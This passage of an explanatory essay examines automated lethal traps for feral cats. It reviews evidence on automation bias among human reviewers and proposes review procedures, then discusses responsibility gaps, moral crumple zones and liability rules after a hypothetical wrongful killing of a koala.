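The conflict is greatest inside a haven. Killing the one cat that has got in might be worth ten times an ordinary correct kill, which would lower the threshold from 0.990 to 0.909 if *C* is 100. But when only about one passing animal in 1,900 is a cat, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and other animals would need to give a score of about 0.99995 for the probability of a cat to reach 0.909. Hardly any tester could verify such a score. A cage trap or a shooter is a better way to remove that cat than lowering the threshold.

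## Making human review catch mistakes

Referring doubtful classifications to a person helps only if that person catches the machine's mistakes. In many experiments, people miss a large share of these mistakes, and they tend to miss more when they see the machine's answer first.

### What to tell the reviewer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied people reviewing wildlife pictures from the Serengeti. Software sorted the pictures by whether they showed an animal and passed the least certain cases to a person.

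In existing records, individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of the pictures correctly and the software 97.2%. The researchers calculated that the two together would be more accurate than either alone if the software passed just 1% of the pictures to volunteers. But the volunteers in those records hadn't known that any software was involved. To find out how people behave when they do know, the researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the pictures that the software had passed on. They chose pictures so that the software's best guess was right half the time, and varied the message that came with each one.

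| | Message did not mention that the software had deferred | Message mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Software's guess hidden | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| Software's guess shown | about 56% correct | about 59% correct |

(The two approximate figures follow from the averages in the paper.)

Telling people that the classifier had deferred to them helped, perhaps because they took it to mean the picture was hard and looked more carefully. Showing them the classifier's guess did harm. When they were told only the guess and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

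The software's correct answers raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while its wrong answers lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the software about the pictures it got right, so seeing a correct answer changed few people's minds. On the pictures it got wrong, people were close to guessing and were easier to sway.

If a trap's reviewer saw the label "cat" and, like these participants, approved 58% of the software's mistakes, the range of scores worth sending to a person would shrink by about two thirds in the worked example of the referral formula.

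Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every dataset. Two experts who work with Serengeti pictures also took the test. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but their other results were somewhat different. Also, no animal's life depended on the participants' answers.

### When the machine gives bad advice

Professionals with years of training can also follow a machine into a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the ratings. They kept the first 10 correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

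| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages may not carry over to a real clinic, where a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. But the drop is very large, and experience reduced it but did not eliminate it.

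The mistake most like a misfire is a false alarm, where the software marks something that isn't there. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false alarms affect human reviewers, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. That is encouraging, though nine readers are too few to show that experts in general resist false alarms.

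Training people to use AI doesn't reliably make them catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

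Two sets of military experiments seem to conflict on how easily people give in to a machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a drone operator. In each round, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember which it had been, then received a robot's opinion, which was actually random, and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases, and the accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, hardly better than chance.

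People deferred to advice much less often in Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, that was right or wrong at random, and changed their answer 23% of the time. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the figure measures how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them.

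In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy, West Point, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the civilians switched to its answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

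The cadets' military training may have helped, but they also took the test three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

The experiments differ most in whether participants could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the plane with a guide. In the drone game, the evidence had disappeared, and participants who deferred to the advice had been less confident beforehand than those who did not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A ranger with the animal in a cage can look again, but one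 looking at a blurred night photograph from a trap is closer to the drone operator's position.

People seem warier when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often said they didn't trust a computer's morals, even when they agreed with its suggestion. A reviewer might therefore question software's recommendation to kill a cat, yet accept without checking that the animal is a cat.

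### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias comes in two forms. A person may do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Both happen because accepting the machine's answer takes less effort than looking for evidence against it.

A more reliable machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites decades of research in which people who monitored a very reliable system checked it less as its failures became rarer. People also get worse at spotting a rare signal the longer they watch for it.

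Wrong shots at Sturt were rare. If the traps had been able to wait for a person's approval, the reviewer would have approved about 27 correct shots for every one that needed refusing, and the wrong ones would have come almost three months apart on average. After a year, the reviewer would probably no longer look carefully at every picture.

Reviewers' alertness can fade quickly. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short computer programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch, although the instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only the basics. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so asking them how sure they were would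 have revealed few of the unfixed errors.

In other tasks the code visibly failed. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors right after one of these failures, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller, but the results suggest that seeing code fail once won't keep a reviewer careful for long.

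People are less likely to check when they are in a hurry. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they checked less when rushing to finish something. In the later aircraft experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds added time pressure but also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the whole cause.

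Reviewers may also be reluctant to take responsibility for overruling the machine. People generally blame someone less for allowing harm than for causing it, even when the result is the same. If a device kills unless somebody objects, a reviewer who stays silent can feel they have only allowed the death. If the device needs approval first, the reviewer has to act before an animal dies. None of these experiments tested that difference for lethal devices, but requiring the device to hold fire when nobody answers has little downside.

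### Shooting down friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing the two crew of a British Tornado and the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The Patriot's software is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings to a complicated series of human and machine failures, including failures in the software's automated tracking and identification. An error by the automated aid started the sequence, and the established practice of relying on automatic settings made a launch more likely.

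Under that practice, a soldier at an air-defence console can stop a wrong shot only by departing from routine when doing so seems most dangerous. A ranger would face the same problem, with less at stake, if the agency expected quick approval of whatever the software flagged.

Telling people to distrust the machine does not solve the problem, because they may then reject correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

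### How accurate people are on their own

Hunters and professional shooters also shoot the wrong animals, and occasionally people. A fair standard for a trap and its reviewer would take into account how often that happens, but good error rates are scarce. Accident reports and bag counts may record what someone hit by mistake, but calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of non-targets the shooter saw and left alone, which hardly anyone writes down.

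Some people have no choice but to identify things from pictures, and there are figures for them:

| Who judged | What they judged | Correct without help |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Whether an ordinary Serengeti picture contains an animal | 96.1% |
| People recruited online | The same question, for pictures that the software found hard | 58.4% |
| West Point cadets | Friendly or enemy aircraft, in practice rounds | 77% |
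| Young civilians | The same aircraft | 52% |

We can't tell from these figures how accurate a professional shooter would be. A shooter watches a moving animal, often for longer than a camera does, and can decide to wait, but may also be tired and working in the dark. The table does show that human accuracy depends heavily on how difficult the case is.

Wildlife studies can also hide human error by using human labels as the correct answers. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, compared a classifier with two wildlife researchers and assumed the researchers were right because they were skilled and their labels matched. That assumption is reasonable for a hedgehog in a garden but less safe for a dark shape in the rain, because two experts can make the same mistake about it.

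A land manager choosing between a trap and a shooter could measure both. A camera on the rifle scope would record the animals the shooter passed over as well as those that died, and someone who had not been there could identify them later from the recording. Without a measurement like this, we can't say whether the traps at Sturt, which fired at 0.65% of passing kangaroos, did better or worse than a person would have.

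### Does required review make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they can do harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
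2. The evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them.
3. So the condition leaves the risks in place but makes the algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard.

Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead.

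This could happen with traps. A regulator who would never allow an unsupervised trap among Tasmanian devils might allow one if a ranger had to approve each firing from a photograph. If the ranger approved nearly everything, the devils would be worse off than if the regulator had refused.

The second premise is questionable, because reviewers do catch some of an AI system's mistakes. In the trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found that 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant false statements. They caught most of these, and cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. Bondi and colleagues also cite research on a child-welfare hotline, in which staff noticed many of a risk-scoring tool's mistakes. The instructions for a workshop in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore overstated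 the premise when they told participants that people are unable to increase the accuracy of AI systems.

Much of the evidence against reviewers also comes from artificial settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial tasks, or of theory. A radiologist with a real patient might be more careful than one in an experiment. But real work also brings boredom, interruptions and pressure from managers, so reviewers could do worse in more realistic studies.

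Another reply is to accept that people are unreliable and design institutions accordingly. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2024) draws on democratic theory's long-standing assumption that people with power may misuse it. He proposes principles such as collective decisions, limited terms for overseers and a duty for them to justify their actions. Green would probably welcome much of this, since he also wants to rely more on institutions. They differ mainly on whether the rules should still centre on the individual overseer.

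Green's conclusion seems right about untested review, but it is weaker against review that has been shown to work on the actual cases. A regulator could apply this to traps by giving no credit for a human reviewer until the operator shows how many wrong kills that reviewer stops. Until then, the regulator would approve the device only if it were acceptable without the reviewer.

### How to set up a review

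The following procedure is for devices that can wait, such as a cage trap or a slow underwater robot:

1. Choose reviewers who know the local animals well.
2. Have them record their own answer before they see the machine's.
3. Limit how many cases they judge in one sitting, and never let a deadline count as approval.
4. Mix in cases with known answers, including past mistakes, and tell the reviewers how they did.
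5. Record how often they refuse, and how often they are right to.
6. Let them refuse a kill, or stop the device, without asking anyone.
7. For the gravest cases, have a second person judge independently, and kill only if both approve.

Skill at the task seems to help reviewers catch mistakes. Very experienced readers did best when the AI was wrong about the mammograms and brain scans, and the best programmers caught the most hidden errors in code. Familiarity with AI is a poorer predictor. Frequent users of AI agents did no better in the coding experiment, and in the nine-country survey the people most likely to follow the AI knew a little about AI, rather than nothing or a lot. None of these studies assigned people to different levels of skill, but together they suggest that an ecologist would review the classifier's output better than a software enthusiast.

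The second step has the best experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people used witness statements and help from a fictitious AI to judge whether defendants were guilty. The AI's mistakes harmed their judgments more when they saw its assessment before making their own. The paper also describes earlier experiments on predicting defendants' behaviour before trial and on finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. In both, people gave better answers when they judged first, though in the meal experiment this did not eliminate the bias.

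If the device asks for review only before killing an animal it has labelled as a cat, the reviewer can infer the label even when it is hidden. The manager can prevent this by also sending pictures that the device labelled as something else. The message can still say that the classification was uncertain, which helped in the Serengeti experiment.

Telling reviewers how reliable a classifier is may also help them catch its mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be from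 1.4 to 13.9. A second classifier could provide a similar warning for a trap. The warning will fail when both classifiers make the same mistake, so reviewers should see it only after giving their first answer.

Limiting reviewers' caseload is sensible, but no experiment here shows what the limit should be. In the coding study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time may not have helped them catch it, because fixing an error also takes time. A better reason for short sittings is that the radiologists correctly cleared fewer healthy mammograms by late morning. At a site like Sturt, with about ten shots a month, the greater danger is that reviewers have too little to do.

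Planted cases help with that and also measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this on experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the traps at Sturt could have waited for a reviewer with the same record, the reviewer would have stopped about 5 of the 11 wrong shots and blocked about 29 of the 293 correct ones. Ignoring the reviewer's pay, the review would have been worthwhile only if a wrong kill did more than six times as much harm as a correct one did good.

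A manager can estimate how often a reviewer wrongly approves animals from a modest number of planted cases. If a reviewer refuses 29 planted non-targets in a row, the manager can be 95% confident that the reviewer would wrongly approve fewer than about 10% of similar animals. The planted pictures should be as difficult as the real ones, and approving one must not set off a live device. There is less evidence that telling reviewers their scores makes them better. In the coding experiment, participants caught 28% of hidden errors before they saw their results and 51% afterwards, but by then they had also had more practice.

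The rate at which reviewers overrule a system does not, on its own, show whether they catch its mistakes. Prison officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and according to Agudo and colleagues, they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend, so the officials may well be too trusting. But a perfect reviewer at Sturt would have refused just 3.6% of the shots, and another reviewer could refuse the same share and be wrong about every one. The manager can check whether a reviewer refuses the right shots by using the planted cases and later checking a sample of real ones.

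None of these studies directly tested the power to refuse, but there is reason to think it matters. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised that the AI had made a mistake and still left their own rating unchanged. A reviewer who notices that an ear looks wrong for a cat must be able to refuse the kill without filling in a long form or being criticised at the next staff meeting. The manager shouldn't reward reviewers for the number of cats killed. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to avoid all responsibility by refusing, because refusing every kill leaves the bilbies unprotected. Some of the planted cases should therefore be real targets.

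A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 30% of non-targets independently, both will approve only 9% of them. Requiring both to approve also lets more targets escape. If each wrongly refuses 5% of cats, nearly 10% will be refused by at least one of them. Real reviewers are less independent than this. The participants in the Serengeti experiment struggled with the same pictures as the software did, and probably with the same pictures as one another. If a photograph doesn't show enough, a second reviewer adds very little.

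In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), two radiologists read each mammogram and then discussed the case. Wildlife reviewers could do the same, as long as they write down their answers before they talk. It would be better still to give the second reviewer different evidence, so that one person judges the photograph and the other examines the animal in the cage.

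## Assigning responsibility and giving an account after a wrongful killing

Careful reviewers still miss some mistakes, and many traps fire with no reviewer. Suppose a camera-model Felixer passes its photo-only test in a reserve in New South Wales, and a trained ranger arms it. Five weeks later, the trap fires at a koala walking between two trees, and the koala licks off the gel and dies.

Suppose an automated system on a reserve wrongly kills a koala on the basis of a classifier's output. Koalas are a protected species, so people will want to know who is to blame. The ranger had followed the instructions and was asleep at the time, and the manufacturer's engineers had never seen the reserve. Some philosophers think that in cases like this there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

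### Does anyone deserve the blame?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. When a machine keeps learning as it works, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
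3. So when such a machine does harm, it can be unfair to hold either of them responsible.

In Matthias's view, ordinary machines don't raise this problem because the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. But if a lift system that constantly adjusts itself to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, the maker could not have predicted it.

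The second premise does not fit the Felixer well. The laser version follows limits set by its designers, and Matthias accepts that programmers are responsible for errors in that kind of program. The camera version learned to recognise cats from pictures, but it must pass a photo-only test before anyone loads the poison, and a person decides whether its record is good enough.

Matthias would reply that a good record doesn't rule out an error, which is why he dismisses the statistic that 97% of lifts run close to their best. But the ranger can judge whether the risk is acceptable without knowing what the trap will do when a particular koala walks past, which can't be predicted from an error rate. An anaesthetist likewise doesn't need to know in advance which patient will react badly.

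In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits. The commander cannot control a machine that really chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control but is too young to bear responsibility. He concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

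Sparrow is writing about machines much more independent than any trap. He compares existing weapons that may go astray to long-range artillery, where responsibility stays with the officer who decides to fire. A Felixer trap that mistakes a koala for a cat is more like a stray shell than like his robot, which correctly identified the people it bombed. By his reasoning, then, whoever decided to arm the trap is responsible.

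Sparrow's moral premise would also have to be adapted to cover animals. He objects that killing enemies with nobody responsible treats them "like vermin", but the law already classes the trap's targets as pests. Someone who thinks we owe this kind of respect only to people could accept that nobody answers for a koala's death. But Sparrow also makes a practical argument about what people will do if nobody can prosecute them. That argument applies to traps too, because people have less reason to prevent misfires if nobody has to answer for them.

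### Responsibility for choosing to use the trap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be responsible for a harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car by then, but had chosen to drive knowing that a seizure was possible. Similarly, someone who arms a trap can foresee what kinds of accident it might cause, or should have found out, even though they cannot foresee when an accident will happen.

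This works well for the koala, because the national guidance warns that the older traps may endanger koalas. It works less well for an animal that nobody had reason to expect, and the chapter concedes that a gap may remain when harm is unforeseeable. Unlike the driver, the ranger also has official permission to take the risk. If the test was thorough and the risk was reasonable, the ranger is responsible for taking the risk but may have done nothing wrong.

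Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a machine's autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice. An engineer who sends out a driverless vehicle without trying to identify its risks is to blame if it injures bystanders, however unpredictable the vehicle is. A responsibility gap could arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to specify when that happens. Even then he sees little cause for concern, because careless people would still face blame and so have a reason to be careful.

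Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This disagreement is partly about words. A bigger difficulty for Königs is deciding what proper care means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) raise this difficulty in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* against philosophers who point out that we already accept blameless accidents, such as the collapse of a well-built bridge. Engineers have long-established standards for building bridges, but it is still unclear whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI.

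A manager who tests a trap for two weeks, sees 28 animals pass without a mistake and then arms it has met the national minimum. But 28 passes are far too few to show that the error rate is below the official limit. The manager could cite the guidance as evidence of having been careful, although the arithmetic would support the opposite conclusion.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real issue is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. In the koala case, that shifts attention from the night of the shot to the test and whoever judged it sufficient.

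Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technologies. People could perhaps learn to treat a faulty trap somewhat like a dangerous dog, by restraining and retraining it. That might protect other koalas, but it wouldn't give anyone an explanation of what happened to the one that was killed.

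### Answering without being at fault

Someone could also agree to answer for the trap before it kills anything. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Because the person consented in advance, holding them responsible is not scapegoating, as singling someone out after the event would be.

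The head of a park service could sign such an undertaking, and everyone would know whom to ask about the koala. But if a software update caused the death, punishing the head of the park service would not fix the cause and could make the software team less careful. The undertaking is useful only if whoever signs it can get the maker's data and stop the programme.

Kiener sets a lower bar in *AI and Responsibility*. On his view, people owe an explanation if they cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death. The parents can demand that he acknowledge his part and explain what care he took.

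Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", and he thinks AI creates an abundance of it. On his view, the software engineers, the testers, the official who assessed the site and the ranger could all be answerable for the koala's death. Other philosophers think people have to answer only for what reflects their judgement, which a blameless accident doesn't. For traps, Kiener's view has a practical advantage, since an explanation can prevent the next death whether or not anyone was at fault. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm.

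Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four problems that are often all called the "responsibility gap". The last column gives an example of each for the trap.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An update and a slight slope together cause the shot, and nobody could have foreseen the combination |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The ranger cannot say why the trap took a koala for a cat |
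| Public accountability | An official explanation to the public | The park service refers questions to the maker, which keeps its algorithm secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | The software team assumes that wildlife is the ranger's concern |

None of these four gaps requires machine learning. Large organisations produced similar gaps long before AI, because many people contribute to each decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that a single fix, such as software that explains itself or a new liability law, would close all four. With present-day traps, a lack of explanations seems a more likely problem than a lack of people to blame.

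### Moral crumple zones

When many people have contributed to an accident, the blame may still fall on just one of them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

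In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and with each new label it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

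The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the staff in each car from two people to one.

The board found that Vasquez's phone had distracted her from watching the road, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, and the state's poor oversight as contributing factors. One Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

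The safety driver failed to do her job, so it would be wrong to treat her as blameless. But Uber had made a person's life depend on one employee staying alert while a machine did nearly all the driving.

If a ranger set a trap where the ground in front of it was uneven, the photographs may well show the mistake. A flaw in a secret algorithm, or a regulator's misjudgement in accepting a two-week test, is harder to find. Investigators who stop at the first human error they find will therefore usually hold the ranger responsible.

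### The New South Wales order

The NSW EPA's December 2022 order shows how one government has divided the duties. Users normally get the poison from an authorised control officer, usually a public official trained in pest control and chemicals. Before handing over any cartridges, the officer must assess whether the person should have them and whether the site is suitable, and must refuse if either answer is no.

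The user needs a pesticide qualification and a certificate from a Felixer training course. The user must also be the landholder, the landholder's agent, or someone working for one of four public bodies. Other conditions apply in the field:

- The landholder must consent in writing, and an agent's authority lasts for at most 12 months.
- The user must follow the precautions in the officer's risk assessment, record the position of every trap, and remove all the cartridges when the programme ends.
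- Every landholder with a boundary within one kilometre must get at least 72 hours' notice, repeated every six months. The notice has to name a contact, warn about pets and explain how to get advice if the trap doses the wrong animal.
- Warning signs must stand at the entrances and every five kilometres along public roads through or beside the site.

The maximum penalty for breaking the order is A$60,000 for an individual and A$120,000 for a company. After the koala's death, an investigator could quickly establish who armed the trap, who assessed the site, who consented and where the trap stood. That is an achievement, since many accounts of automated harm fail to answer these questions.

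The order regulates the machine much less. It has no rules on firing modes or software updates, and it doesn't require anyone to report a misfire. It defines the Felixer by the companies that developed and supply it, so the permission covers any version of the software. Thylation, the maker, also runs the compulsory training course, including the part on risks to non-target animals. Thylation knows the trap better than anyone, but it also leases the traps, so it may not dwell on their weaknesses.

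Most of the order's conditions apply only to people who get their cartridges from an authorised officer. Read literally, they don't apply to an officer who uses the cartridges personally, so the order would not require that officer to notify the neighbours, or require anyone else to assess the site. This may be a drafting mistake, and the cartridge label or another law may impose the missing requirements.

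A ranger breaks the order by forgetting to record a trap's position, but not by killing a koala while following every condition. A company whose update caused the shot doesn't break the order either. Other laws, including the state's Pesticides Act, still apply to both, but nearly all the penalties under the order itself fall on people in the field, which makes the crumple zone part of the law.

### Fault-based and strict liability

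Liability law determines who pays for harm. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to show that somebody caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the claimant has to show only that the defendant's activity or, under many product laws, a defective product caused the harm, even if nobody was careless.

Suppose the trap had killed a neighbour's dog. Under a fault-based rule, the dog's owner might have to show that the ranger put the trap too close to the boundary, or that the maker released an update without testing it. The maker holds much of the evidence, and the park service and the maker can each blame the other. Under strict liability, the dog's owner would only have to show that the trap poisoned the dog. The park service would pay, and could then argue with the maker about who should bear the cost.

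Australian consumer law makes manufacturers strictly liable for some harm from products with safety defects. The law counts animals as goods, so it might cover a pet, but probably not a lamb that a farmer was raising for sale. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when it supplied the product. A manufacturer might well raise that defence about a neural network.

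A koala has no private owner to sue for it, so liability to owners gives nobody a reason to protect it. A regulator could instead charge a fixed sum for every confirmed misfire, without having to prove anyone negligent, and spend the money on the species concerned. At the rate recorded at Sturt, a hundred traps would misfire about 80 times a year. A charge of A$500 per misfire would then cost A$40,000 a year, or A$400 per trap. Halving the number of misfires would save A$20,000 a year.

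Operators would mostly be reporting on themselves, so such a charge would tempt them not to look at their photographs. The regulator would need a penalty for concealing a misfire that is much larger than the charge, and preferably its own copy of the photographs. The charge would also have to cover poisoned baits, perhaps at an estimated rate, to avoid pushing managers back to using them.

The remaining objection is that it's unfair to hold people responsible if they took every care. This is a strong objection to punishing them but a weaker one to making them pay compensation. Königs separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, and suggests that someone who isn't blameworthy might still fairly have to pay. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A small conservation group could insure its traps, and premiums that rose with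 each misfire would keep some pressure on the group to prevent them.

It seems best to apply strict liability to compensation and misfire charges, and to reserve fines or prosecution for people who were careless or hid something. The ranger who did everything right would then never face a criminal charge over the koala, although the park service might still have to pay.

### Who can demand an explanation for a koala?

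Accountability needs a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences. The lorry driver in Kiener's example has to face the child's parents. When a wild animal such as a koala is killed, someone has to take up the matter on its behalf, and everyone who might do so has some limitation.

A regulator is the obvious choice because it can suspend permission to use the poison, but it can act only on misfires that somebody reports.

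Animal ethics committees can stop a research project, as the university committee for the Sturt trial could have done. In Australia, these committees generally oversee research and teaching, so their role may end when a trial becomes routine pest control. The traps could then receive less scrutiny as their number grows.

Owners of pets and livestock have the strongest personal reason to ask for an account, and the notice to neighbours lists whom to call. A landowner can also withdraw consent, which may matter a lot on Aboriginal land, where the traps are spreading.

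Courts can compel evidence, and in New South Wales any person can ask the Land and Environment Court to stop a breach of the state's biodiversity law. A conservation group would therefore not have to show that the koala's death harmed it personally. It would still have to show a breach, and there may not be one if the trap was lawfully armed and killed the koala because of a classification error.

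Journalists and members of the public can request documents from a government agency, but may not be able to get the maker's documents. A funder can ask about misfires and refuse the next grant if it dislikes the answer, which is much quicker than going to court. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* includes guiding questions for funders and charities as well as for people in the field.

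All of this favours animals that people care about. A koala's death would get into the newspapers, but an ordinary wallaby's might not prompt even one complaint. Reporting should therefore be automatic, so that it doesn't depend on complaints.

### What Robodebt shows about a full account

The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make one harder to give. Accounts of very simple systems can also be delayed, and Australians waited years for one.

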